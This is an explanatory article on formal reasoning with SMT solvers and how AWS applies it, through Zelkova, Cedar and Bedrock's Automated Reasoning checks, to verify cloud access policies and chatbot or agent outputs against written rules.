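# Checking chatbots and AI agents with formal reasoning tools first built for cloud access policies

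## What it means to prove that a rule holds

Automated reasoning uses algorithms to search for mathematical proofs about systems, such as a proof that two versions of a program do the same thing or that no stranger can read a private file. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, applies it to security. AWS customers write access policies, which are sets of rules that determine who may do what to which resource and under what conditions. A mistake in one can expose a company's data to the whole internet. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a 2019 post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, describes tools that translate these policies into logic and then prove or disprove statements about every possible request.

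AWS and several academic groups have since applied the same techniques to chatbots and AI agents. Byron Cook, who leads this work at Amazon, argues in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* that a lack of trust often keeps such tools out of production. People may hesitate, for example, to let an agent move money in and out of their bank account or to rely on a chatbot's reading of the zoning rules. He thinks only a combination of neural networks and formal proof can supply that trust, which is a strong claim from someone whose team builds the proofs. The underlying logic is fairly simple, and a single refund rule can show most of it.

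### A refund rule as a formula

Suppose a shop has this rule: refunds only within 30 days of purchase, and a refund above $200 needs a manager's approval. To turn it into logic, someone first has to pick variables and give each a type. Let *days* be the number of days since the purchase and *amount* the refund in dollars, while *approved* and *refund* are each either true or false. The rule becomes:

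refund → (days ≤ 30 and (amount ≤ 200 or approved))

The arrow means "if … then". Translating even this short rule requires a choice, because the $200 limit could apply to a single refund or to the total refunded on one order. The formula applies it to each refund separately, so a customer who returns two $150 items doesn't need a manager.

A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of values makes it true. The refund formula is satisfiable because a $50 refund on a 10-day-old purchase, paid without approval, makes it true. A formula is valid if every assignment makes it true. The refund formula is not valid, because a refund on a 45-day-old purchase makes it false. A valid formula, such as "amount ≤ 200 or amount > 200", would be useless as a rule because it excludes nothing. A formula is contradictory (or "unsatisfiable") if no assignment makes it true. The refund rule becomes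 contradictory when combined with the facts that the purchase is 45 days old and that the shop paid the refund.

A formula is valid exactly when its negation is contradictory. A program that only searches for satisfying values can therefore prove a formula by establishing that no values satisfy its negation.

### Proof by searching for an exception

Suppose the manager wants to know whether the rule guarantees that no refund above $500 goes out without approval. Nobody can check every possible refund one by one, but one can describe an exception (refund true, amount above 500, approved false) and search for values that fit both that description and the rule. The rule requires every refund to be at most $200 or approved by a manager, and the exception is neither. The search therefore finds no such values, which proves that the claim follows from the rule.

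With a threshold of $100, the search finds an assignment of 10 days, $150 and no approval. This assignment is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the rule holds and the claim fails. It doesn't show whether the rule or the claim needs fixing. The manager may have misremembered the threshold, or the rule may be laxer than the shop intended.

A claim follows from a set of rules exactly when the rules together with the claim's negation are unsatisfiable. If the rules already contradict one another, they remain unsatisfiable whatever is added, so every claim follows, along with its opposite. Suppose the shop adds a promise that every return within 60 days gets a refund. For a 45-day-old purchase, the promise requires a refund and the older rule forbids it, so a check that misses this conflict would prove both that the customer gets the money and that the customer doesn't. The remedy is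 to check first that the rules and the facts of the case can all be true together. Such conflicts seem to be common in real rulebooks. Cook lists them among the biggest challenges in the field, and Amazon's staff had trouble agreeing on rules when they tried to define what AWS policies mean.

The same search can compare two versions of a policy. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how this works for Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for writing access policies. Each set of policies is encoded as a formula, and a solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other denies. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give an example from a to-do-list application. One policy let any user create a list and view the lists they own, and another barred interns from creating lists. A rewrite combines the two into one policy. The solver finds a request that the old policies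 allow but the new one denies, in which an intern named aaron tries to view his own lists. The rewrite had accidentally barred interns from both actions, and adding one condition to the new policy fixes the mistake.

A test could also have caught this, if somebody had thought to write it. Tests cover only the cases people pick. If a developer types "amount < 200" where the rule has "amount ≤ 200", tests at $50, $150 and $250 all pass. The two versions differ only at $200, so a solver that searches for a difference between them can return only that amount.

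*Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) describes a bug in a routine that searches a sorted array by repeatedly computing the midpoint between two positions. When both positions are 2³⁰, their sum is too large for a 32-bit integer and wraps around to a negative number, so the program reads outside the array. Tests on arrays of ordinary size would never reveal this. A solver that models 32-bit arithmetic finds the values that trigger the bug. A solver that models the variables as ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap around, would prove the routine correct even though it can still fail. A proof covers every case in the model, far more than any test suite could, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

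### How the solver searches

SMT solvers, short for "satisfiability modulo theories", carry out these searches. An SMT solver takes a formula, which may involve numbers, strings and other data, and decides whether any values make it true. If such values exist, the solver supplies them. Its core is a SAT solver, which handles only true/false variables. The SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what the guess forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Separate "theory solvers" handle arithmetic, strings and so on.

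De Moura and Bjørner explain how the parts cooperate, and the $500 claim illustrates their scheme. The solver first treats "amount ≤ 200" and "amount > 500" as true-or-false variables, p and q, and ignores their meaning. The rule plus the exception requires that p or *approved* be true, that q be true, and that *approved* be false. The SAT solver proposes making p and q true. The arithmetic solver rejects this, since no amount is both at most 200 and above 500, and adds the constraint that p and q can't both be true. The SAT solver now has no assignment left to try, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This exchange always ends, because a finite number of variables can yield only a finite number of new constraints.

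Deciding whether a formula with true/false variables can be satisfied is NP-complete, so a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems. Nobody knows whether one exists, which is the open P versus NP question. The theoretical worst case improved in October 2026, when OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially, refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But the worst case is a poor guide to how long it takes to check the policies people actually write. SAT solvers could already check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables when de Moura and Bjørner wrote their article, and Cutler and colleagues needed 75 milliseconds on average to encode and solve questions about the policies of three example applications.

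### Decidable, sound and complete

A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of them correctly in finite time. An analysis is sound if it never reports a property as holding when it does not, and complete if it never raises a false alarm, so that every counterexample it produces is real. Soundness and completeness are always relative to the model. (Amazon's "soundness rate" for its chatbot check is something else, a measured percentage.)

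Getting all of these properties at once is hard, as an example from Cedar shows. In Cedar, groups can sit inside other groups, but never in a circle, so if team A is in team B, team B can't be in team A. Cutler and colleagues show that a straightforward encoding misses this rule, so the solver can return an impossible world in which each team contains the other. Because it allows this false alarm, the encoding is incomplete. Adding a constraint that no team contains itself, and another for chains of membership, makes the encoding undecidable, because the constraints must hold *for all* teams and the supply of possible teams is unlimited. The solver may then time out or return "unknown".

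They solved this by noticing that any one policy expression involves only a finite set of entities, here just the two teams, so it is enough to impose the constraints on those. With that change, the solver finds a difference between two policy conditions exactly when one exists. They had proved this on paper when the article appeared, but a version in Lean, a system for writing computer-checked proofs, was still in progress.

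This method works because Cedar can express so little. A Cedar policy has no general loops or side effects, always terminates, and reads a limited set of records, so the whole policy becomes one formula of fixed size. A program with a loop has no such formula, because each additional pass gives a different formula, with no obvious end, and a counter inside the loop can grow forever. Verification tools get around this by abstraction. De Moura and Bjørner discuss a loop that takes and releases a lock while two counters climb. They replace both counters with a single true/false variable that records whether the counters are equal, which is all one needs to know about them to verify the locking. A different program would need a different abstraction, and no method finds a good one every time. The problem already appears in richer policy languages. Rego, a popular competitor to Cedar, builds on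 the logic language Datalog and allows recursive rules, and Cutler and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

Because the restrictions forbid loops, a rule can't add up a list of unknown length. A shop that wants to cap each customer's refunds at $1,000 a month has to compute the running total somewhere else and pass it to the rule as a number, and the proof doesn't show that this number is correct.

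### Agents, traces and time

A chatbot produces text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), uses "agent" to mean a system in which a language model selects and sequences actions. In software, an agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside function, such as "refund order 1182, $150". The model only writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out. A component called a gateway can therefore be placed between the agent and its tools to receive every call and
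 refuse it if necessary. Loop-free rules handle tool calls well because each call is a small record with a name and a few typed fields.

Some rules, however, concern the order of events, and a single call doesn't contain enough information to check them. Checking that the agent verified a customer's identity before paying a refund requires the trace, which is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results. Temporal logic adds operators for such sequences to ordinary logic, and three of them are enough to express many of these rules.

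"Always" requires a condition to hold at every step. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a rule that, always, if the agent is not authenticated, it does not access data. "Next" refers to the following step, as in the rule that, always, if the agent makes a tool call, then next it verifies the output. Agent traces are finite, so a tool call at the last step breaks this rule because no step follows it. "Eventually" requires something to happen at some later point, without a deadline, as in the rule that, always, if a customer requests a refund, then eventually the customer gets an answer.

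The rule about data access is a safety property and the rule about answering customers is a liveness property, a difference that matters for enforcing them. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction its standard form. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point in the execution, and nothing afterwards can undo it. Cook's example of a specification (a formal statement of what should hold) requires that calls to two procedures, p and q, strictly alternate. This is a safety property because the trace p, q, p, p violates it at the fourth call, whatever comes next. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that satisfies the property, so a customer who hasn't been answered yet may still get an answer later.

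Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of executions is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. In "a manager eventually approves, and no refund goes out before that," the first half is the liveness property and the second is the safety property. A gateway can enforce the safety property by refusing calls, but refusing calls can't make the manager approve.

People rarely mean "eventually" literally. In *safety and liveness*, the software writer Hillel Wayne points out that a message about meeting for brunch is useless if it arrives ten days late, and he suggests counting late arrival as a liveness failure too. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, however, an explicit deadline turns the rule into a safety property. "The customer gets an answer within ten minutes" fails at a definite moment, and a program watching the trace can detect it. Without a deadline,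 the program can still check for an answer once the agent has finished and the trace is complete.

### The model, its output and the rules around it

When a company advertises that it has "proved" something about an AI system, the meaning of the claim depends on what the proof is about. A proof about the language model itself would have to cover every text the model might produce in response to every possible prompt. Most systems that apply formal reasoning to chatbots and agents instead prove things about the model's output or about the rules around the model.

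A proof about an output checks one finished answer or plan against the rules. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer with a 45-day-old purchase that no refund is possible. The refund rule and the age of the purchase contradict the negation of that answer, so the answer follows from them. If the purchase had been 20 days old, the solver would have found a counterexample and the same answer would have failed the check. Each result applies only to the answer that was checked.

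A proof about the rules around the model covers all requests in advance. If the gateway applies the refund rule, no unapproved refund above $500 gets through, whether the model requested it because it misread the order or because a customer persuaded it to. The shop can replace the model without redoing the proof. Cook's banking example is a larger proof of this kind, showing that a bank's system of agents will not pass information between its consumer and investment wings. The shop's guarantee depends on every refund passing through the gateway, and on the *approved* field being true only when a manager has approved the refund.

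## Zelkova: proving who can reach a cloud resource

AWS built Zelkova to answer questions about access policies, such as whether a stranger can read a company's files. Zelkova translates the policy and the question into a formula, which it passes to SMT solvers. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the translation in enough detail to work through a small policy by hand.

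### From policy to formula

An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies requests, and specifies the principals (the users, accounts or services that make requests), actions and resources it covers. It can also set conditions, such as requiring the request to come from a particular network. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (Gacek, 2020) shows a typical allow statement, which lets one AWS account perform the action `s3:GetObject` on `my-bucket/*`. S3 is AWS's file storage service, a bucket is a container for files, `GetObject` means reading a file, and the asterisk stands for any file name.

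AWS denies every request by default. An allow statement lifts that default, a deny statement overrides any allow statement, and the order of statements makes no difference. The whole policy therefore has a simple logical form:

policy = (at least one allow statement matches) and not (at least one deny statement matches)

A statement matches a request if the request's principal, action and resource all appear in the statement's lists and every condition holds. An allow statement alone doesn't determine which requests the policy permits, because a deny statement may cancel part of it.

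Most of the encoding deals with text, since principals, actions and resources all have names. In these names, an asterisk stands for any number of characters and a question mark for exactly one. When a pattern has only one or two asterisks, Zelkova uses simple string operations, so "cs2\*/Exam\*" becomes "starts with cs2 and contains /Exam". For "ab\*bc", the encoding checks that a string starts with ab and ends with bc, but it must also explicitly exclude "abc", which passes both tests only because its one b counts toward both. With more asterisks, such tests aren't enough because they don't check the order of the letters in the middle. For example, "acbd" starts with a, contains b and c, and ends with d, but it doesn't match "a\*b\*c\*d" because c comes before b. For these patterns, and for any pattern with a question mark, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more general notation for describing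 sets of strings.

Zelkova encodes IP addresses as bit vectors, which are fixed-length rows of 0s and 1s. A range such as 11.22.33.0/24 covers every address that shares its first 24 bits, so the formula compares those bits and ignores the last eight. Numbers are the easiest part to encode because the policy language can only compare them. It has no addition or string-length operation.

Conditions also need a true-or-false variable for whether the request includes the relevant information. Backes and colleagues show why with two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send messages on condition that the source is "mytopic". The first uses an ordinary equality test, which fails if the request has no source. The second adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the test, so the condition applies only to requests that have a source, and anyone can send messages by leaving the source out. A checker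 that only looked for a restriction on the source would find one in both policies.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation, as in Cedar's analysis, is to search for a request that one policy allows and another forbids. Backes and colleagues use a university bucket called cs240 as their example. Policy A lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants ("tas") read both the exam and the answers. Policy B lets everybody read everything in the bucket, except that students can't read the answers. With p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, the two policies become:

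A = (a = getObject and p = students and r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
or (a = getObject and p = tas and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

B = (a = getObject and r starts with cs240/)
and not (a = getObject and p = students and r = cs240/Answer.pdf)

To find out whether A allows anything that B forbids, the solver looks for values that satisfy "A and not B". Policy A allows only two kinds of request: a student reading the exam, and a teaching assistant reading either file. Policy B allows both, because the only thing it forbids when someone reads a file in cs240 is a student reading the answers. "A and not B" is therefore unsatisfiable, which means that B allows everything A allows.

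The reverse query, "B and not A", has many solutions. One is a request by a principal called "guest" to read cs240/ClassRoster.pdf. Policy B allows it because its allow statement covers every principal and every file in the bucket. Whoever wrote B was probably thinking about students and the answer sheet, and made the class list public by accident.

Running the query in both directions shows whether the first policy is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. In 2018 the service returned only this result, without a concrete request to show the user why a check failed. Backes and colleagues listed that feature as future work.

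Customers can use the same comparison to check a security rule by writing the rule as a policy. Suppose the university wants files read only from its own network. It writes a policy that allows getObject from that network and all other actions from anywhere, then checks that the real policy is no more permissive. If the written policy didn't allow other actions, the check would fail for any bucket that also allows uploads.

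### A hard problem with fast answers

The wildcards make these questions PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class and at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of one million policy questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and build the formula. One reason is that real policies rarely contain the complex patterns that make the problem hard. Backes and colleagues found that when a check was unsatisfiable, simple string constraints were always enough to explain why. For instance, if a policy allows only reading and the question is about writing, the solver can answer without analyzing the file names.

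The other reason is that Zelkova starts several solvers at once and takes the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3, CVC4 and Z3Automata, an AWS extension of Z3 that turns regular expressions into finite automata (simple machines that read a string one character at a time). Backes and colleagues recorded which solver finished first on one million satisfiable and one million unsatisfiable checks. Z3 finished first on about 96% of the checks in each group, and CVC4 on nearly all the rest. Z3Automata finished first on only 525 checks, all of them satisfiable.

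The custom solver often won on checks where Z3 and CVC4 would have run forever. For example, neither could determine whether any string matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". None does, because the first pattern is a stricter version of the second. At ten million satisfiable checks a day, even a share as small as 525 in a million comes to more than 5,000 checks. If every solver runs out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, the service returns "unknown".

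### A fixed meaning for "public"

Zelkova was fast, but it wasn't easy to use. To check a policy, customers had to decide which property mattered, express it in the form Zelkova accepts, and interpret the result. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues acknowledged in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020) that many users lacked the technical skill this required. AWS first addressed the problem by writing the specification itself for the question that worried customers most, whether a resource is public.

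Amazon S3's Block Public Access feature relies on this specification. New S3 buckets are private by default, but users can change that. The feature's settings override policies that would make a bucket public, according to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) reported in *Block Public Access* that the underlying check covered millions of policies every day.

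The hard part is defining "public" without asking customers whom they trust. AWS infers whom they trust from the policy. If a policy refers to a particular account or network, the check treats it as trusted, sets aside its access, and looks for any access that remains. AWS gives the example of a policy with one statement that allows everybody in and another that denies anyone outside organization o-12345678. Zelkova finds that only the organization's members can get in, so the policy isn't public, whereas a checker that searched for "allow everybody" would label it public. The inference can't detect typing errors, so if the customer enters the wrong organization's number, the check will treat that organization as trusted.

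IP addresses didn't fit this scheme. A company may own millions of them, so a long range can be legitimate, but a policy that lists enough long ranges lets in the whole internet. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, report that AWS talked to customers and settled on a limit of 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, addresses. This is the size of a "/8" block, the largest that a single organization owns. A policy passes if it admits up to that many addresses and counts as public if it admits more. The solver can prove whether a policy exceeds the limit, but the choice of limit is a judgment.

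SMT solvers are good at finding one solution and bad at counting them all. D'Antoni and colleagues avoid the count by grouping addresses that the policy must treat alike. In their example, Alice may connect from any address beginning with 14 or 15, Bob may connect from any address beginning with 20 or 21, and a deny statement blocks every address beginning with 14. (Usernames don't count as trusted because AWS doesn't assign them, as it does account numbers.) This gives three groups:

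| Addresses beginning with | Size of group | Does the policy let anyone in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 16,777,216 | No |
| 15 | 16,777,216 | Yes, Alice |
| 20 or 21 | 33,554,432 | Yes, Bob |

The solver only needs to test one address from each group and add up the sizes of the groups that pass, which fits into a single query. The total here is 50,331,648, so the policy is public. One of Zelkova's newer solvers, NFA2SAT, can't do arithmetic, so D'Antoni and colleagues also wrote a version that works out beforehand which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. In the example, Bob's group exceeds it alone, and the other two groups exceed it together.

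They tested both versions on 700,000 policies containing IP addresses, with the three-second limit that AWS uses in production. Both took 8 milliseconds on average. The version with arithmetic timed out on 13 policies and the version without it on 7. Even a few timeouts matter, because a sound check can't classify a bucket as "not public" without a proof. It has to treat a timeout as a failure, so a customer who has done nothing wrong may find the bucket locked.

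### Listing who has access

Many customers deliberately share data with a supplier or another department, so they need to know more than whether it is public. In December 2019, AWS launched IAM Access Analyzer, which lists who has access. (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is AWS's permission system.) Users check whether they intended each entry on the list, so they no longer have to define a correct policy in advance.

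There are too many possible requests to list individually, since there are 10¹² possible account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible addresses in IPv6, the newer internet address format. The list has to be short and describe groups of requests instead. Backes and colleagues call their solution "stratified abstraction" and illustrate it with a three-statement policy. The first statement allows requests from the networks vpc-a and vpc-b, the second allows requests from organization o-2, and the third denies requests from vpc-b unless they come from organization o-1.

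The only values that matter here are the two networks, any other network, the two organizations, and any other organization. These give nine combinations, and the policy allows five. Three of those five pair vpc-a with o-1, o-2, and any other organization, so "vpc-a" alone describes all three.

The algorithm avoids this by starting with the broadest description and narrowing it only when necessary. At each step it uses Zelkova to check whether a description includes an allowed request that no narrower description would cover:

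1. It starts with "anyone". Every allowed request involves at least one of the named networks or organizations, so "anyone" is too broad, and the algorithm moves on to the four descriptions that name just one of them.
2. It accepts "from vpc-a", because the policy allows a request from vpc-a by some unlisted organization, such as o-3. It accepts "from o-2" for a similar reason. It rejects "from vpc-b" and "from o-1", because narrower descriptions cover everything the policy allows there.
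3. It combines the two rejected descriptions into "from vpc-b and o-1", which it accepts.

Six queries produce a list of three findings: vpc-a, o-2, and vpc-b together with o-1. Backes and colleagues prove that the list always covers every request the policy allows and that no finding on it is redundant. However, the list can also cover requests the policy denies. Here, the finding "o-2" includes requests from o-2 through vpc-b, which the policy denies. They accept this error because if every finding is acceptable to the user, the policy is too.

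To test the algorithm on difficult cases, they drew 1,387 policies at random from those in use and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. The analysis took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for all but one policy, which took 2.3 seconds. For 64% of the policies, the algorithm's list of findings was at most a fifth as long as the list of all possible findings. For 15%, the algorithm had to try every possibility, so starting with broad findings saved no work.

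A finding describes the access a policy permits. According to AWS's documentation, Access Analyzer doesn't read access logs and will report a possible route into a resource even if nobody has ever used it. This suits a preventive check, but the user has to sort the harmless findings from the dangerous ones.

### Several policies at once

All of these proofs concern a single policy, but AWS may check several policies before it grants a request, including one attached to the resource, one attached to the user and others set by the organization. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show that combining separate Zelkova results can give the wrong answer.

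They imagine a role (an identity that users or programs can take on) called Ace in account 111, which tries to read from a bucket in account 222. Ace's own policy allows this. If the bucket has no policy, AWS denies the request. If the bucket's policy grants access to account 111 as a whole, AWS allows it, because the account can pass its permission on to Ace. But Zelkova compares names, and "111/Ace" isn't "111", so in both cases it finds that Ace's policy allows the request and the bucket's policy doesn't. Since the two results are the same in both cases, no rule for combining them can match AWS's decision each time.

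Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, handles delegation by evaluating the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. To check whether the model matched AWS's authorization software, they ran about 1,500 test cases through the model, the software, and a program they had written from AWS's public documentation. The model and the software gave the same result in every case. The documentation was wrong or incomplete in two unusual cases, and AWS corrected it. The tests varied how policies combine but assumed that Zelkova interprets each individual policy correctly, so the match between model and software is supported by testing but has not been proved.

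*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) points out that tools like Zelkova need a complete policy, which is a further limit when people are still negotiating the rules. If a decision is pending, users have to check each possible outcome separately, and adding a statement later invalidates the earlier result.

### How much AWS uses it, and whether it needs to

In 2018, Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of requests a day. Five years after its launch, it was processing more than a billion SMT queries a day, according to the abstract of the AWS talk *Zelkova*. These figures may not be comparable, since Zelkova sends each question to several solvers. According to Barnett and colleagues, the multi-policy tool received about two million requests a week in 2025. In their sample of one million requests, the median response took 182 milliseconds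 and 99% took less than 349 milliseconds.

More recent totals also include other tools. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that the Automated Reasoning Group's production services handle billions of queries a day. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, the successor to CVC4, handles about a billion solver calls a day across Access Analyzer, the chatbot check and other products.

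*Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker, a UCLA undergraduate and an intern at a cloud-security startup, had built a simplified version of the tool described in the 2018 paper. The talk also warned that a proof is only as good as its specification, and that comparing policies by permissiveness makes broad specifications hard to write. The speaker still encouraged the audience to adopt such tools, but to be realistic about what they add.

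A billion queries a day is weak evidence against this objection because checks start automatically. AWS Config, which audits customers' settings, runs a new check whenever a relevant policy changes, and AWS's internal security tools rescan accounts on a schedule. The volume would be just as high if a much simpler program gave the same answers. It would be far more informative to count the real policies on which Zelkova and a well-designed pattern matcher disagree, but the 2018 and 2020 papers measure speed and the length of the findings instead.

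The individual examples are better evidence for Zelkova. A pattern matcher could easily raise a false alarm about the policy that lets in everybody and then denies all outsiders, and miss the message queue that anyone can use by omitting the source. Somebody could add a rule for each case, but only after thinking of it. When the check can lock a bucket automatically, a false alarm cuts off legitimate users and a missed case leaves data exposed, so Zelkova's guarantee seems worth a fraction of a second of computing.

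The point about specifications is harder to dismiss, and AWS had largely conceded it by 2020. The built-in definition of "public" and the lists in Access Analyzer exist because most customers would not write their own specifications.

### Why access policies suit a solver

Zelkova's formulas are also unusually easy to check, because the AWS software that grants or refuses each request gives a policy an exact meaning, whatever its author intended. Engineers can run the same request through the formula and the software and see whether the answers match. They have no such test for what the shop meant by the $200 limit in its refund rule.

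The format of a request is also known in advance. Each request has a principal, an action, a resource and a set of labelled values, and these are the variables the solver has to consider. Like Cedar, the policy language has no loops, so each policy can be translated into one finite formula.

Finally, many customers want to know the same thing, whether they have accidentally let everyone on the internet read their files. A small team of specialists could therefore define "public" once, spend years refining the definition, and offer it to everyone as a one-click setting.

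## Automated Reasoning checks: testing a chatbot's answer against a written policy

Refund policies and employee handbooks lack most of what makes access policies easy to check, but companies still want chatbots to answer questions about them. Language models sometimes invent rules that these documents don't contain. AWS built Automated Reasoning checks to catch these errors by testing whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy. The checks are part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications that use language models. AWS released a preview in December 2024 and the full version in August 2025, which it introduced to customers in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025).

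In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues explain how the service works (the paper revises one posted under the same title by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues in 2025). Before the chatbot goes live, language models translate the policy document into logic, and the company's staff can correct the result. Later, each time the chatbot answers, several language models translate its answer into logic too, and an SMT solver determines whether the answer follows from the policy. Researchers use the term "autoformalization" for translating ordinary language into logic with a language model.

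### From document to policy model

The translated document is a policy model, which consists of variables and rules. Each variable has a name, a type and a description in plain English. An and colleagues use a short policy on park admission as their example. In the low season, the park charges 75% of its regular fee, which becomes this rule:

(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))

The notation is SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to. In words, if it is low season, then the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee.

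The service first splits the document into short spans, because language models make more mistakes when they reason over a long text full of irrelevant passages. For each span, a language model picks out the statements that it can express in logic and writes types, variables and rules for them. It keeps the span's earlier definitions in context so that it doesn't define the same thing twice. If the output breaks SMT-LIB's grammar, the service sends the faulty lines and the error messages back to the model, which tries again. This loop catches only malformed logic, so it misses a well-formed rule with the wrong number in it.

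Next, the service combines the spans. Two spans may use different names for the same thing, such as *tenureMonths* and *monthsOfService*, and then a rule about one has no effect on the other. To find such pairs, the service computes an embedding for each variable, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups variables whose embeddings are very similar and merges each group into one variable. If two variables share a name but are in different groups, it renames them. It then updates the rules to match and removes exact duplicates. Grouping by similarity can wrongly merge variables such as an item's price and the amount refunded for it, which are closely related but not always equal.

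The result can be large. An and colleagues ran the process on a document of 274 pages and got 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

### What the rules can express

A variable can be true or false, a whole number, a real number, or one value from a fixed list, such as PARENTAL, MEDICAL or BEREAVEMENT for a type of leave. Rules combine variables with "and", "or", "not", "if … then", comparisons and arithmetic. They can't contain quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). An and colleagues left quantifiers out because regulatory documents are meant for human readers and so rarely need complicated ones.

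Variables that describe one person seem to be enough for most rules. "Every employee with a year's service gets parental leave" applies to all employees, but each question to the chatbot concerns one employee, so a rule about that employee's tenure is enough. A rule such as "no two managers may be on leave at once" fits less well, because it relates several people and the model has variables for only one.

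Automated Reasoning checks can do arithmetic, while Zelkova only compares numbers. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage policy under which a customer who pays less than 20% of the price up front can't have a conventional mortgage. To check an answer about a customer with $30,000 to put down on a $350,000 house, the solver divides one variable by another, gets 8.57%, and rejects the claim that the customer qualifies.

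No algorithm can answer every question about rules that multiply unknown whole numbers together. Byron Cook told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that AWS's access-policy tools avoid this problem because the questions they handle are all decidable. In practice, customers usually include the numbers in their questions, which reduces the problem to ordinary arithmetic.

However, the service has no variables for free text, which most of Zelkova's encoding deals with. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises customers to check text such as passwords with ordinary code.

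### Vetting the policy model

An error in the policy model can affect every answer that depends on the faulty rule, so An and colleagues recommend that people who know the subject check the model before using it. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, lists unused variables, rules that contradict one another, and groups of rules that share no variables with the other rules. Such a group may be harmless, or it may mean the service failed to merge two names for the same thing.

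Reviewers can also read the rules. Experts see SMT-LIB, while everyone else sees English sentences that the service builds from fixed templates. A language model would write smoother sentences but might change their meaning. If a rule is wrong, the reviewer can explain the problem in plain English and a language model will edit the rule. To help reviewers compare the rules with the source document, AWS splits the document into numbered statements of one fact each and links every rule to the statements that support it.

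Reading the rules carefully gives strong assurance, but it becomes difficult when hundreds of them interact. The service therefore uses the solver to generate test cases, each a combination of values that the rules permit, and a reviewer decides whether each case could really happen. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a company that offers parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months. The solver generates a case in which a full-time employee is eligible after three months. A reviewer would reject this case, and the service would then propose a change to the rules.

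The rule "If an employee is full-time and has worked here for 12 months, the employee is eligible" covers the people who qualify but doesn't exclude anyone else. Someone writing the rule or checking it against the handbook could easily miss this gap because the rule looks complete. The example of a three-month employee on parental leave makes the gap hard to overlook.

These generated cases involve no translation, so if one looks wrong, the fault must be in the rules. To test the translation too, customers write sample questions and answers along with the finding they expect. In one of AWS's tests, a full-time employee of two years asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. If the test fails, a language model may have recorded the employee's tenure as 2 months instead of 24.

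AWS has since automated more of this work. The service can write sample questions and answers from the source document, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a feature that works out how to change a policy so that it passes its tests. This saves effort, but if someone enters the wrong expected result for a test, the feature may change a correct rule to match it.

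### Translating each answer several times

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. The premises, P, are the facts of the case, and the conclusion, C, is the chatbot's claim about them. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they qualify for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. P is "isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18", and C is "eligibleForParentalLeave = true". A longer answer can produce several pairs, and the service checks each one separately.

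The models rely heavily on the variable descriptions. AWS compares two descriptions of *tenureMonths*. The first, "How long the employee has worked", doesn't give a unit. The second specifies complete months of continuous employment, with a note that two years means 24 months. With the first, a model might enter 2 instead of 24, or might not use the variable at all.

To catch mistakes, the service has several language models translate the same text and uses the solver to compare the results. Each pair of premises and conclusion gets a confidence score:

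confidence = (number of translations that support "if P, then C") / (total number of translations)

A translation supports the statement if the statement follows from it logically and the translation leaves P possible. The second condition is needed because anything follows from an impossible premise. If one model wrongly recorded every purchase as 10 days old, its translation would rule out a 45-day-old purchase, and without the second condition it would count as support for any conclusion about such a purchase. By default, the service uses three translations and requires all three to support the pair.

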